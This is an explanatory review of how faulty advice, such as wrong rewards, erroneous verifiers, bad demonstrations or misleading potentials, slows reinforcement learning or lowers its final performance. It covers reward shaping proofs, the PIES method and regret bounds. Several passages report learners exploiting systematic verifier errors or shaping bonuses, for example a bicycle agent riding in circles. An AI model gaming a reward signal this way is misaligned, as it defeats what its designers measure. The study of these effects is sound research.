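# How misleading or low-quality advice affects AI learning: slower progress or worse final performance

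## What counts as advice, and how to tell slow learning from a worse result

Machine learning systems rarely learn from experience alone. A teacher approves or disapproves of a robot's moves, an annotator labels photographs, or a program marks a language model's answers, and the system adjusts to fit. Advice, in the broad sense, is any such guidance from an outside source, and the advisor is that source, whether a person, a program or another model. An advisor's mistakes may only slow learning, or they may leave the learner permanently worse at the task. The title of *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) refers to these two outcomes. They are easy to confuse because, for much of training, a slow learner and a permanently limited one both perform worse than a well-advised one.

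Researchers disagree on what counts as "advice". Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, limit the term to signals that a teacher can give without performing the task. This excludes demonstrations, though they note that some researchers include them. The broader definition suits a study of misleading advice, because a clumsy demonstration can mislead a learner as easily as a wrong instruction.

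### The basic vocabulary

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated agent, Sophie, has to bake a cake. At each moment the kitchen is in some state (flour in the bowl, eggs still on the shelf) and the agent picks an action. The agent receives a reward for finishing the cake. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, formally a probability for each action in each state.

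The reward arrives only at the end, so the agent needs a way to judge earlier moves. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a finished cake earns a reward of 1. Putting the filled tin in the oven has a value of 1, pouring the batter one step earlier has a value of 0.9, and adding the eggs before that has a value of 0.81.

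The agent does not know these numbers at the start. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q for every pair of state s and action a, and corrects it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for pouring the batter is 0.5, the best estimate for the next move is 1 and α is 0.3, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.62. Over many attempts, information about the reward spreads backwards from the oven step to the egg step.

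An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one, so it has to explore. A common method is to take that action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. A learning curve plots average reward against the amount of training.

In Sophie's Kitchen, a human observer can also add a reward or a punishment at any moment by drawing a green or red bar whose size sets the amount. Suppose (this goes beyond the original experiment) that an eggless cake earns a reward of 0.6 and that the observer wrongly punishes the agent by 0.5 whenever it adds eggs. Skipping the eggs is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Adding them is really worth 0.81, but an agent that trains on the sum of both rewards will learn a value of 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and keep baking eggless cakes however long it trains. If the observer instead only tells the agent to skip the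 eggs, and the agent usually obeys, its early cakes will still be poor. But when it explores and adds the eggs anyway, it receives the full reward, so its estimate climbs towards 0.81 and it has reason to stop following the advice. The observer is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second the agent still receives the true reward, the score that measures what the designer wants, unmixed with the advice.

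### The channels by which advice enters

| Channel | What the learner receives | Is there a separate true reward to check it against? |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | A number on top of the task's own reward | Yes, if the learner keeps the two numbers apart; no, if it trains only on their sum |
| Suggested action | A move to make now, or a rule for when to make it | Usually: the learner makes the move and sees what the task pays |
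| Demonstration | A complete performance of the task | Only if the learner also practises for reward; a pure imitator has none |
| Label | The supposedly correct answer to an example | No, unless someone supplies other labels known to be good |
| Verdict on an answer | "Right" or "wrong" from a verifier, the program or model that marks a language model's output | No: the verdict is the reward |
| Text in the prompt | A hint, an opinion, some worked examples | Usually no: the model has only what it already knows to set against the text |

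*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes evaluative advice from the reward function only by its origin. Designers define the reward function for a specific environment, while evaluative advice comes from an observer or some other external source. Once a program has added the two together, the learner cannot tell which part of the total is advice.

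The effect of a suggested action depends a lot on where the designer feeds it into the agent. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places: the reward, the value estimates, the policy, and the single decision. Advice that enters only at the decision changes what the agent tries but doesn't directly change its stored estimates, so the agent learns from what happens when it follows the advice. They also report a comparison by Knox and Stone in which methods did better the more directly they acted on the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the value estimates. That comparison covered human feedback in general, both right and wrong, but its result is consistent with the egg example.

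Verdicts are the hardest case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a language model using a verifier's decisions as the only score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for a verifier that stays fixed during training. They concluded that the observations available to the training process are in general insufficient to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their remedy is to add information from audits that check whether some of the answers are actually correct.

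Even where a true reward exists, the learner has to act to receive it. Bignold and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that some berries are poisonous, either by eating them and falling ill or from a friend's warning. If the warning is false, only someone who eats the berries will find out. A learner that obeys every prohibition gets no evidence against a mistaken one, so exploration affects how much damage bad advice can do.

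### How advice goes wrong

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer was right. A marker who has a one-in-five chance of reversing any verdict makes random errors, because neither the question nor the wording of the answer affects the chance of a mistake. A systematic error depends on some such feature and therefore recurs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives simple examples. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

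Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the same distinction. The rate of random error stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic error can change as the learner comes to produce or avoid the feature that triggers it. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate the learner eventually faces. Some adaptation is harmless, as when a learner responds to the string checker by writing fractions. It is harmful when the error is exploitable, meaning a systematic error that rewards wrong outputs and that the learner can learn to trigger, because the learner then produces more of those wrong outputs.

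The terms "random" and "systematic" describe the pattern of an advisor's mistakes, not their causes. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list confusion, poor knowledge, noise and intentional malice as reasons an advisor may be inaccurate. They also list delay in delivery. An instruction to add the eggs, though sound when the advisor gave it, is useless if it reaches the agent after the tin has gone into the oven.

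An advisor's own score can hide its limited skill. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots to wipe a table by either of two routes and then used them to advise beginners. A specialist in the shorter route had earned an average of 0.111 per attempt during its own training, while a generalist that had practised both routes had earned about −0.004. Yet the generalist's pupils learned faster and collected more reward than the specialist's. The specialist had never visited some situations, so it had no basis for preferring any action in them. Errors of this kind are systematic because the advice is good in situations the advisor knows but arbitrary in the rest.

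An advisor that intends harm can give wrong advice in any pattern. For example, it can give good advice until the learner trusts it, then give a few pieces of wrong advice where they will do the most damage. The overall share of wrong advice is therefore a poor measure of the danger such an advisor poses.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

The names for the three outcomes come from Egashira and colleagues, who trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Each name describes the curve of true reward, set beside the curve that clean guidance produces:

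- Delay: the curve runs below the clean one but ends at about the same level.
- Plateau: performance improves, then settles below the clean level.
- Collapse: performance falls during training, often to near zero.

The meaning of "plateau" varies a little. Gupta and Joshi use it only when the true reward stalls while the verifier's reward keeps rising, and they say "lower endpoint" when a run finishes below the clean one. A wider sense that covers both cases is easier to apply across different kinds of advice, because it only requires comparing final performance, the level of true reward at which learning settles given enough time.

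A small calculation shows how delay and plateau get mixed up. Let accuracy after t steps of training be

accuracy = ceiling × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The ceiling is the learner's final performance, and the constant τ sets how fast it learns. After τ steps, the learner has covered about 63% of the distance to its ceiling. In a hypothetical example, one learner has clean guidance, a second learns half as fast because of bad advice, and a third learns at the normal speed towards a lower ceiling.

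| Learner | Ceiling | τ | Accuracy at 150 steps | Accuracy at 1,000 steps | Steps to reach 0.75 | Average accuracy over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 179 | 0.81 |
| Delayed | 0.90 | 200 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 358 | 0.72 |
| Capped | 0.80 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 277 | 0.72 |

At 150 steps the delayed learner looks by far the worst, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that its advisor had done the most damage. The delayed learner overtakes the capped one at about 416 steps, when both are near 0.79. By 1,000 steps the delayed learner has nearly caught up with the clean one, while the capped learner will never exceed 0.80.

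The choice of measure matters as much as the stopping point. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists several measures that researchers use to compare learners with and without outside knowledge. One is time to threshold, the number of steps a learner takes to reach a chosen performance level. The capped learner reaches 0.75 in 81 fewer steps than the delayed learner but never reaches 0.85. Total reward up to a fixed point barely distinguishes the two, since over 1,000 steps the delayed learner averages 0.721 and the capped learner 0.720. Only asymptotic performance, measured after both learners have converged, separates a temporary loss from a lasting one.

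Real curves are less tidy than this formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on fitting S-shaped curves to the training of language models:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and B and C_mid describe how quickly the model approaches that ceiling. The experiments varied the training method, not the quality of advice, but they show that speed and ceiling can change independently. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A better arrangement for generating answers and training on them in parallel brought the model to a similar ceiling with less computation. Some methods that did better with small amounts of computation did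 worse with large amounts, as in the example where the curves cross.

### What a study has to report

A study first has to measure the true reward. The score that the learner trains on can't replace it, because that score can rise while correctness falls, under conditions that Moya and colleagues derive. Egashira and colleagues chose sums as their task partly for this reason, since a program can compute every correct answer and track real accuracy alongside the faulty verdicts.

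The run has to be long enough for the curve to flatten, which is expensive for large models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve typically flattens too late for most training runs with limited computing budgets to reach that point. It also fitted two formulas to such runs, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling and a logarithmic curve without one, and both matched the data almost perfectly. A good fit to the early part of a curve is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling lies, or that there is one. Extrapolation does help to a degree, as Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and predicted the next 50,000 well. But an S-shaped curve can only rise towards its ceiling, so it cannot predict a collapse.

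Two baselines are also useful. Comparison with an unadvised learner shows whether the advice helped, and comparison with a learner given error-free advice shows how much the errors hurt. The two can lead to different conclusions. In the table-wiping task of Cruz and colleagues, robots whose advisors were right about three-quarters of the time did not do significantly better than a robot that learned alone, while flawless advisors helped a great deal. The faulty advice looks nearly harmless if the unadvised robot is the only baseline, but harmful when compared with flawless advice.

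A single training run proves little because the result can depend on random choices. A number called the seed fixes these choices in advance, so researchers repeat an experiment with different seeds to see how much the outcome depends on luck. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for instance, uses nine seeds. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a faulty verifier in which training collapsed with five of ten seeds. At that rate, a team that ran three seeds would have a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse, and might then report that the verifier was safe.

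Finally, the experimenter should not tune the learner to the advisor's error rate if nobody would know that rate in practice. Cruz and colleagues varied obedience, the probability that the learner follows a piece of advice. When much of the advice was wrong, learners that obeyed a quarter of the time did much better than those that always obeyed. When the advice was consistent, full obedience worked well. A researcher who knows how bad the simulated advisor is can pick the matching setting and make the method look robust. In a fair test, the researcher fixes the setting first and then tries it with both good and bad advisors.

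## Proofs that added rewards can leave the final behaviour unchanged

The best-known example of a well-meant bonus that ruined the final behaviour comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted a learner to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. A beginner would almost never reach the goal by luck, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The learner ended up riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus on half of each lap and lost nothing on the other half. More training would not have helped, since circling earned more reward than reaching the goal.

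Reward shaping means adding rewards as guidance. In the bicycle case, the advice to get closer to the goal was sensible enough, but the result was still a plateau. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that added rewards of one form cannot cause this, however bad the advice behind them.

### How the added rewards cancel

The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner then receives the task's own reward plus

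F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and the move back costs roughly as much. If the bicycle's potential rose as the distance to the goal fell, the outward half of each lap would cost about what the inward half had earned.

Consider a path through four states, s₀ to s₃. The learner counts the second reward at γ times its size and the third at γ² times, so the three added rewards contribute:

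- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do the γ²Φ(s₂) terms, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the path ends at s₃ and the designer has set the potential of final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. On a path that never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks towards zero because γ is below 1, so again only −Φ(s₀) remains.

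This remainder depends on where the learner started and on nothing it did afterwards. With the added rewards, the optimal value of every action a in state s therefore changes by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best. A policy that is optimal with the added rewards is therefore also optimal without them, however misguided the potential is.

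Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the cancellation applies to totals, not to single steps. Suppose a state has a potential of −10, the learner can wait there, and γ is 0.9. Waiting forever earns the same discounted total, 10, as leaving at once for a state with zero potential, even though each turn of waiting earns a positive reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

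Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no reward attached to moves is certain to preserve the optimal policy unless it is based on potentials. Bahrpeyma notes that other rewards can still be safe, though people sometimes read the proof as ruling them out. For example, Forbes and colleagues (2024) showed that bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states can be safe if the program subtracts every bonus before the attempt ends and calculates each correction without using later actions.

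### An example with a bad potential

Suppose a learner can take action A, which reaches the goal immediately for a reward of 1, or action B, which passes through a side state and reaches the goal one step later for the same reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9. A bad advisor rates the side state highly. The designer can encode that advice as a potential of 5 on the side state and 0 everywhere else, or as a plain bonus of 5 for entering the side state.

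| Reward scheme | Action A | B, first step | B, second step | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Potential of 5 on the side state | 1 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |
| Plain bonus of 5 for entering it | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 |

The plain bonus permanently makes B the better action, just as the wrong punishment did for the eggless cake. Under the potential, A is still better, by 1 to 0.9, but B looks excellent until the learner discovers the −4.

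The Q-learning rule from the previous section shows how long that takes. In this example, the learning rate is 0.5, the learner already knows that A is worth 1, and its other estimates start at 0. One random try of B raises B's estimate to 2.25, so the learner now prefers B. The estimate rises to 2.48 after the second try, then falls as the loss on the second step feeds back, reaching 2.14 after the third try, 1.43 after the fifth and 1.01 after the eighth. After the ninth try it is 0.96, below A's value of 1, and the learner returns to A. Without the advice, B's estimate would never have risen above 0.9, and the learner would have tried B again only by chance.

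So the bad potential delays learning by eight attempts. The size of the error matters less than one might expect, at least in a world this small. A potential of 500 would raise the number of attempts from 9 to 17, because each attempt roughly halves the remaining error.

### A bad potential as a wrong first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, gives a simple account of why the harm wears off. He compared two learners. The first starts with some table of estimates Q and receives the added rewards. The second receives no added rewards, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experiences. The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

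r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second, whose estimates are Q + Φ, in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can come out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore make the same correction, so the gap between their tables is still Φ(s) after the first update and, by the same argument, after every later one.

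The two also behave identically, provided they choose actions by the differences between estimates. Most common rules do this, including the rule of usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. In the example, giving the side state a potential of 5 has the same effect as starting with an estimate of 5 for that state. Experience corrects that estimate as it would any other wrong one.

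*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) says in an appendix that the conditions under which shaping and initial estimates have the same effect are unrealistically strict. Wiewiora's proof is for a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it also holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate shifts others.

Even good advice can help less than expected, depending on the learner's initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the best possible potential, the true value of each state, in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. With this potential, an optimal move earns exactly zero in total and every other move earns less. If all estimates also start at zero, a good move the learner has tried looks no better than a bad one it hasn't, so it has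 to try the bad moves to rule them out. Starting the estimates slightly below zero avoids this, because a good move then looks better than untried ones as soon as the learner tries it. In theory, adding a constant to the potential makes no difference to the final policy, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which doing so measurably improved learning in neural networks.

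### Potentials for actions

Advisors often have opinions about actions ("turn left here") that a score for states can't express. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 by giving a potential to each pair of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The same cancellation now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions in a state. This distorts the learner's values, so the learner has to correct for it by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

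If the learner skips this step, correct advice can lead it to the wrong action. Suppose A and B are again worth 1 and 0.9, and a good advisor gives A a potential of 0.5. After enough training, the learner estimates A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, so it picks B if it chooses the higher estimate. If it adds the potential back first, it compares 1 with 0.9 and picks A.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended both versions to neural networks and to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press an accelerator. They proved that using the same potential for all actions in a state preserves the optimal policy, even when that policy is partly random. In their experiments, which included a car climbing a hill and several agents moving around landmarks, learners with advice finished tasks faster and collected more reward. The designers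 had based that advice on knowledge of the task, so the experiments don't show how the method copes with bad advice.

### A guarantee that did not hold

Few people can express what they know as a table of potentials, but most can easily approve or disapprove of a move. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method intended to accept any such signal and still leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee failed, and the failure went unnoticed at first.

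The method builds on a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who showed that a potential may change during training. The terms still cancel if the program uses the potential's current version when the learner leaves a state and the next version when it arrives, since the arrival term of one step is then the departure term of the following step. Harutyunyan and colleagues let the program learn the potential from the advice. Alongside its ordinary value estimates, it maintains a second set, Φ, trained on the advisor's rewards with the sign reversed. When Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

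Φ(s, a) = −(advisor's reward) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advisor's reward. The added reward ends up equal to the advice itself.

That should have been a warning, because a learner that trains on the task reward plus the raw advice has the same problem as the bicycle rider. Only adding the potential back can protect it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the learner should add back the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ starts at zero, there would then be nothing to add, and the learner could pick the action with the highest estimate.

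Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The added rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φ at time t, not −Φ₀, so the original correction is right only for the first state and action the learner meets. At every later step, the correction has to add back the current potential.

The mistake went unnoticed because the original experiments used only helpful advice. In one, the learner had to get from the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid to the bottom right, and an advisor rewarded every move right or down. In the other, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart and got a small reward for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both experiments, and the advised learners did learn faster than unadvised ones.

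They then tried a bad advisor in a grid of four cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the attempt, and the advisor added a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. In 50 runs, the learner with the original method never settled on the shortest path. It still failed when they raised the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% and then to 50%. An unadvised learner solved the task within a few attempts. The learner with the corrected method was slower but did find the shortest path.

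When the researchers replaced the bad advisor with one that rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner unexpectedly did worse than a learner with no advice, although it eventually learned the task. For moves that the advisor rewards, Φ is negative and becomes more so during training. The learner's estimates are based on earlier, less negative values of Φ, but it adds the latest value when choosing a move. It therefore underrates the moves the advisor recommends until Φ stops changing. The correction stopped advice from ruining the final behaviour, as it could under the original method, but it also lost the faster learning that the original method could provide.

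### Fading the advice to zero

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the task reward only. It learns Φ from the advice as before, but uses it solely to choose actions, picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is needed because Φ contains the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ is 1 in the first attempt and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches zero, after which the learner acts only on its own estimates.

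In the four-cell grid, PIES learners found the shortest path despite the bad advisor. With the good advisor, they learned a little faster than unadvised learners, though the task is so easy that advice could save little time. The gain was clearer in the 20 by 20 grid and in the pole task. The researchers tested only good advice in those two larger tasks, so the evidence that PIES withstands bad advice comes from the four-cell grid.

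The way they set C is also a problem. They tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 in the small grid and reported the best one for each advisor, which was 5 for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one. They say they matched the fading speed to the quality of the advice, but a designer who knew that quality in advance would have little need for protection against bad advice. Without that knowledge, the designer has to choose between fading good advice too early and keeping bad advice for too long. The same researchers later ran the slow setting with the bad advisor, and the learner reached the shortest path soon after the advice had faded. The wrong setting delayed learning but didn't harm final performance, as the theory predicts. Other methods avoid a fixed schedule by having the learner estimate during training how much to rely on the advisor.

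### What the proofs assume

The theorem of Ng and colleagues shows that the set of optimal policies stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find one of them. The standard proofs of that require the learner to try every action in every state indefinitely and to store each value exactly, in a table. In the earlier example, a learner that had never tried A would have stayed with B, with or without the potential, because B's 0.9 is higher than A's untested estimate of 0. PIES has the same requirement. If the share of random moves reaches zero before the advice ends, the learner may never test the actions the advisor discouraged.

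The advice must also cancel or fade, and small programming mistakes, such as in how final states are handled, can prevent this. If the side state in the example were a dead end that ended the attempt, a potential of 5 on it would give the learner 4.5 on arrival, and no later step would take the 5 away. The dead end would then be worth more than the goal. Grześ (2017) showed that this kind of mistake changes the policy the learner settles on, and Bahrpeyma adds that a program that learns its potentials will not set them to zero at final states unless the designer makes it do so.

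Another such place is the store of past moves that many modern systems keep and train on repeatedly. If the potential changes, a program might update an old move's arrival term but not its departure term, so that the two no longer match. Updating both together restores the form that Ng and colleagues require, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each update. Bahrpeyma's review contains no proof of how neural networks behave under these conditions. Some networks remain influenced by their starting point, so a wrong first guess may not fade as it does in a table.

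Nor do the proofs help when a verifier's verdict is the whole reward, since there is then no separate task reward to preserve.

Even where every assumption holds, the proofs set no limit on the delay. Wiewiora pointed this out, citing earlier work on how starting estimates affect the search for a goal. Suppose a corridor of 20 rooms leads to a goal, and in each room one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. A learner whose estimates are all zero has no reason to prefer either action, so it chooses at random until it first reaches the goal. That requires 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average. With 30 rooms, it takes about 2.1 billion.

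A constant potential of 1 in every room except the goal would help a great deal. It is equivalent to starting with an estimated value of 1 for every action. Each action the learner tries then turns out worse than estimated, which makes the untried ones look better, so the learner works through them systematically. In deterministic tasks like this one, the time to find the goal then grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

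A constant potential of −1 has the opposite effect. Every action the learner has tried looks better than those it hasn't, so it repeats familiar actions and tries new ones only through occasional random choices. Wiewiora notes that in such cases the learning time can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a learner with the second may not find that policy in a practical amount of time.

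## Proofs of how much wrong advice can cost

To limit the damage from bad advice, researchers first need a way to measure it. The usual measure is regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with behaving optimally from the start. If the best policy earns r* per step on average and the learner earns r₁, r₂ and so on, its regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = (r* − r₁) + (r* − r₂) + … + (r* − r_T)

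If regret grows more slowly than T, for example in proportion to √T, it is called sublinear. The average loss per step then shrinks towards zero, so the learner ends up about as good as the best policy and has only lost time. With linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, the average loss per step stays the same and the learner's final performance is worse.

The delayed and capped learners from the first section illustrate the difference. Compared with a constant accuracy of 0.90, both have a cumulative shortfall in accuracy of about 180 after 1,000 steps. The delayed learner's shortfall will never go above 180, however long it trains, while the capped learner's reaches 1,080 by step 10,000 and keeps rising.

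### Choosing among options with untrusted predictions

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) proves limits on regret for a learner whose advisor predicts the value of each action and may be wrong. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner chooses among A options at every step and receives a noisy reward whose average, between 0 and 1, depends only on the option. There is just one state, so no choice affects what happens later.

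A learner without advice has to sample the options. Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² tries, and each try of the worse one loses Δ on average, so ruling it out loses about 1/Δ. For A options, the total loss is about A/Δ. Differences smaller than Δ take too long to detect, but overlooking them loses at most Δ per step, or ΔT over T steps. The two losses are equal when Δ = √(A/T), and each is then √(AT), which is the standard regret for this problem. Like the other regret formulas in this section, it leaves out constants and logarithms.

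Golowich and Moitra's learner also starts with a predicted value for every option, and its designer sets a number λ between A/T and 1. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. For each option, it keeps a confidence interval, which is the average reward so far plus or minus a margin that shrinks with more tries.
2. For the first λT steps, it explores without using the predictions, always choosing the option whose interval has the highest upper end.
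3. After that, it chooses the option with the highest prediction. If a prediction lies outside the option's interval, the learner replaces it with the nearest end of the interval.

The limit on regret depends on whether the advisor undervalues the best option. If not, regret is at most about

√(|G|T) + √(λAT)

where |G| is the number of options that can fool the learner. These are the inferior options whose predicted value is at least as high as the best option's true value. The second term is the cost of the exploration phase. If the predictions are completely arbitrary, the limit is

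√(AT/λ)

This is because a learner with λT steps of exploration cannot detect differences smaller than about √(A/(λT)), and it may keep losing that much at each of the T steps.

The table uses an example with 10 options, one of which can fool the learner, and λ set to 0.1. It compares the resulting limits with the loss of an unprotected learner stuck on an option 0.1 worse than the best.

| Learner | Regret at T = 10,000 | Loss per step | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Loss per step |
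|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 316 | 0.032 | 3,162 | 0.003 |
| Protected, good predictions | 200 | 0.020 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Protected, arbitrary predictions | 1,000 | 0.100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Stuck on the worse option | 1,000 | 0.100 | 100,000 | 0.100 |

Over 10,000 steps, the protection doesn't guarantee a smaller loss than the stuck learner's, because 1,000 steps of exploration are too few to detect a difference of 0.1 among ten options. Over a million steps, the protected learner explores for 100,000 steps, enough to detect differences of about 0.01, so the limit on its loss is a tenth of what the stuck learner loses.

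These figures leave out large factors, so they show how losses grow, not how large they would be in practice. For example, by the rough count above, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 100 tries, but with the settings in Golowich and Moitra's proof and T = 10,000, an option's margin shrinks to 0.1 only after about 4,100 tries.

Lowering λ strengthens one guarantee but weakens the other. Over 10,000 steps, a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the limit for good predictions from 200 to 132 but raises the limit for arbitrary ones from 1,000 to 3,162. As with the fading speed in PIES, a designer can't choose the best λ without knowing how good the advice is.

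### Why undervaluing the best option is the dangerous mistake

Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 0.6 and every other option gives 0.5. If an advisor predicts 0.9 for one of the inferior options, the error is large, but the learner discovers it by acting on the prediction. As the learner tries that option, the interval narrows around 0.5, and the prediction it uses falls until the best option looks better.

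Now suppose the advisor is right about all the inferior options but predicts 0.3 for the best one. A learner that always chooses the option with the highest prediction gets a reward of 0.5, exactly as predicted. Because the reward matches the prediction, the learner never tries the best option and loses 0.1 at every step. Only the exploration phase can correct this mistake, by gathering enough evidence to raise the lower end of the best option's interval above 0.5. Low starting estimates had the same effect in the previous section's corridor.

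One wrong prediction can make all the correct ones useless if it underestimates the best option. Golowich and Moitra compare two sets of predictions, each wrong about a single option, when the best option gives a reward of 1 and the others give 1 − Δ. If the mistake is to predict 1 − Δ for the best option too, all the predictions are the same and give no help in finding it. Any learner's regret is then at least of order A/Δ, where A is the number of options, which is no better than without advice. If the mistake is about an inferior option instead, their method reduces regret to about 1/Δ. With ten options and a Δ of 0.05, A/Δ is 200 and 1/Δ is 20.

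Slight undervaluation is less serious. Golowich and Moitra show that if the advisor undervalues the best option by no more than ε, this adds at most about ε per step to the first limit. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) examines a related case, where the advice is old data from a similar task. In its simulation of two options with true averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner estimated each option's value by taking its old average and adding an allowance for differences between the tasks. When the estimate for the better option was 0.54, still above 0.5, regret grew only logarithmically and was lower than without the old data, which helped rule out the worse option. When the estimate was 0.45, the learner chose the worse option almost every time and regret grew linearly.

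That second result came from old data with 500 samples of each option. The damage was smaller when the data came from an earlier learner that had been trying to earn reward. The option that was better in the new task had looked poor in the old one, so the earlier learner had rarely tried it and left little misleading evidence.

### What changes with many states

Mistakes can compound when there are many states. Q-learning passes estimates backwards from state to state, so one inflated estimate near the end of a path also inflates the estimates for the moves leading to it. The learner may have to correct the later estimate before it can correct the earlier ones.

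Golowich and Moitra therefore use a more elaborate method. The learner refines the predictions as it gathers experience and discards an action once its upper limit falls below the lower limit of another. It also ends exploration separately in each state, when it is certain enough about that state's value. For S states and attempts of H steps each, the limits are

- good predictions: √(λSATH¹⁰) + √(|F|TH⁵)
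- arbitrary predictions: √(SATH¹⁰/λ)

Here F is the set of combinations of state, action and step at which the predictions can mislead the learner. Predictions now count as good only if they don't undervalue the best action in any state at any step, although the full theorem again allows small errors.

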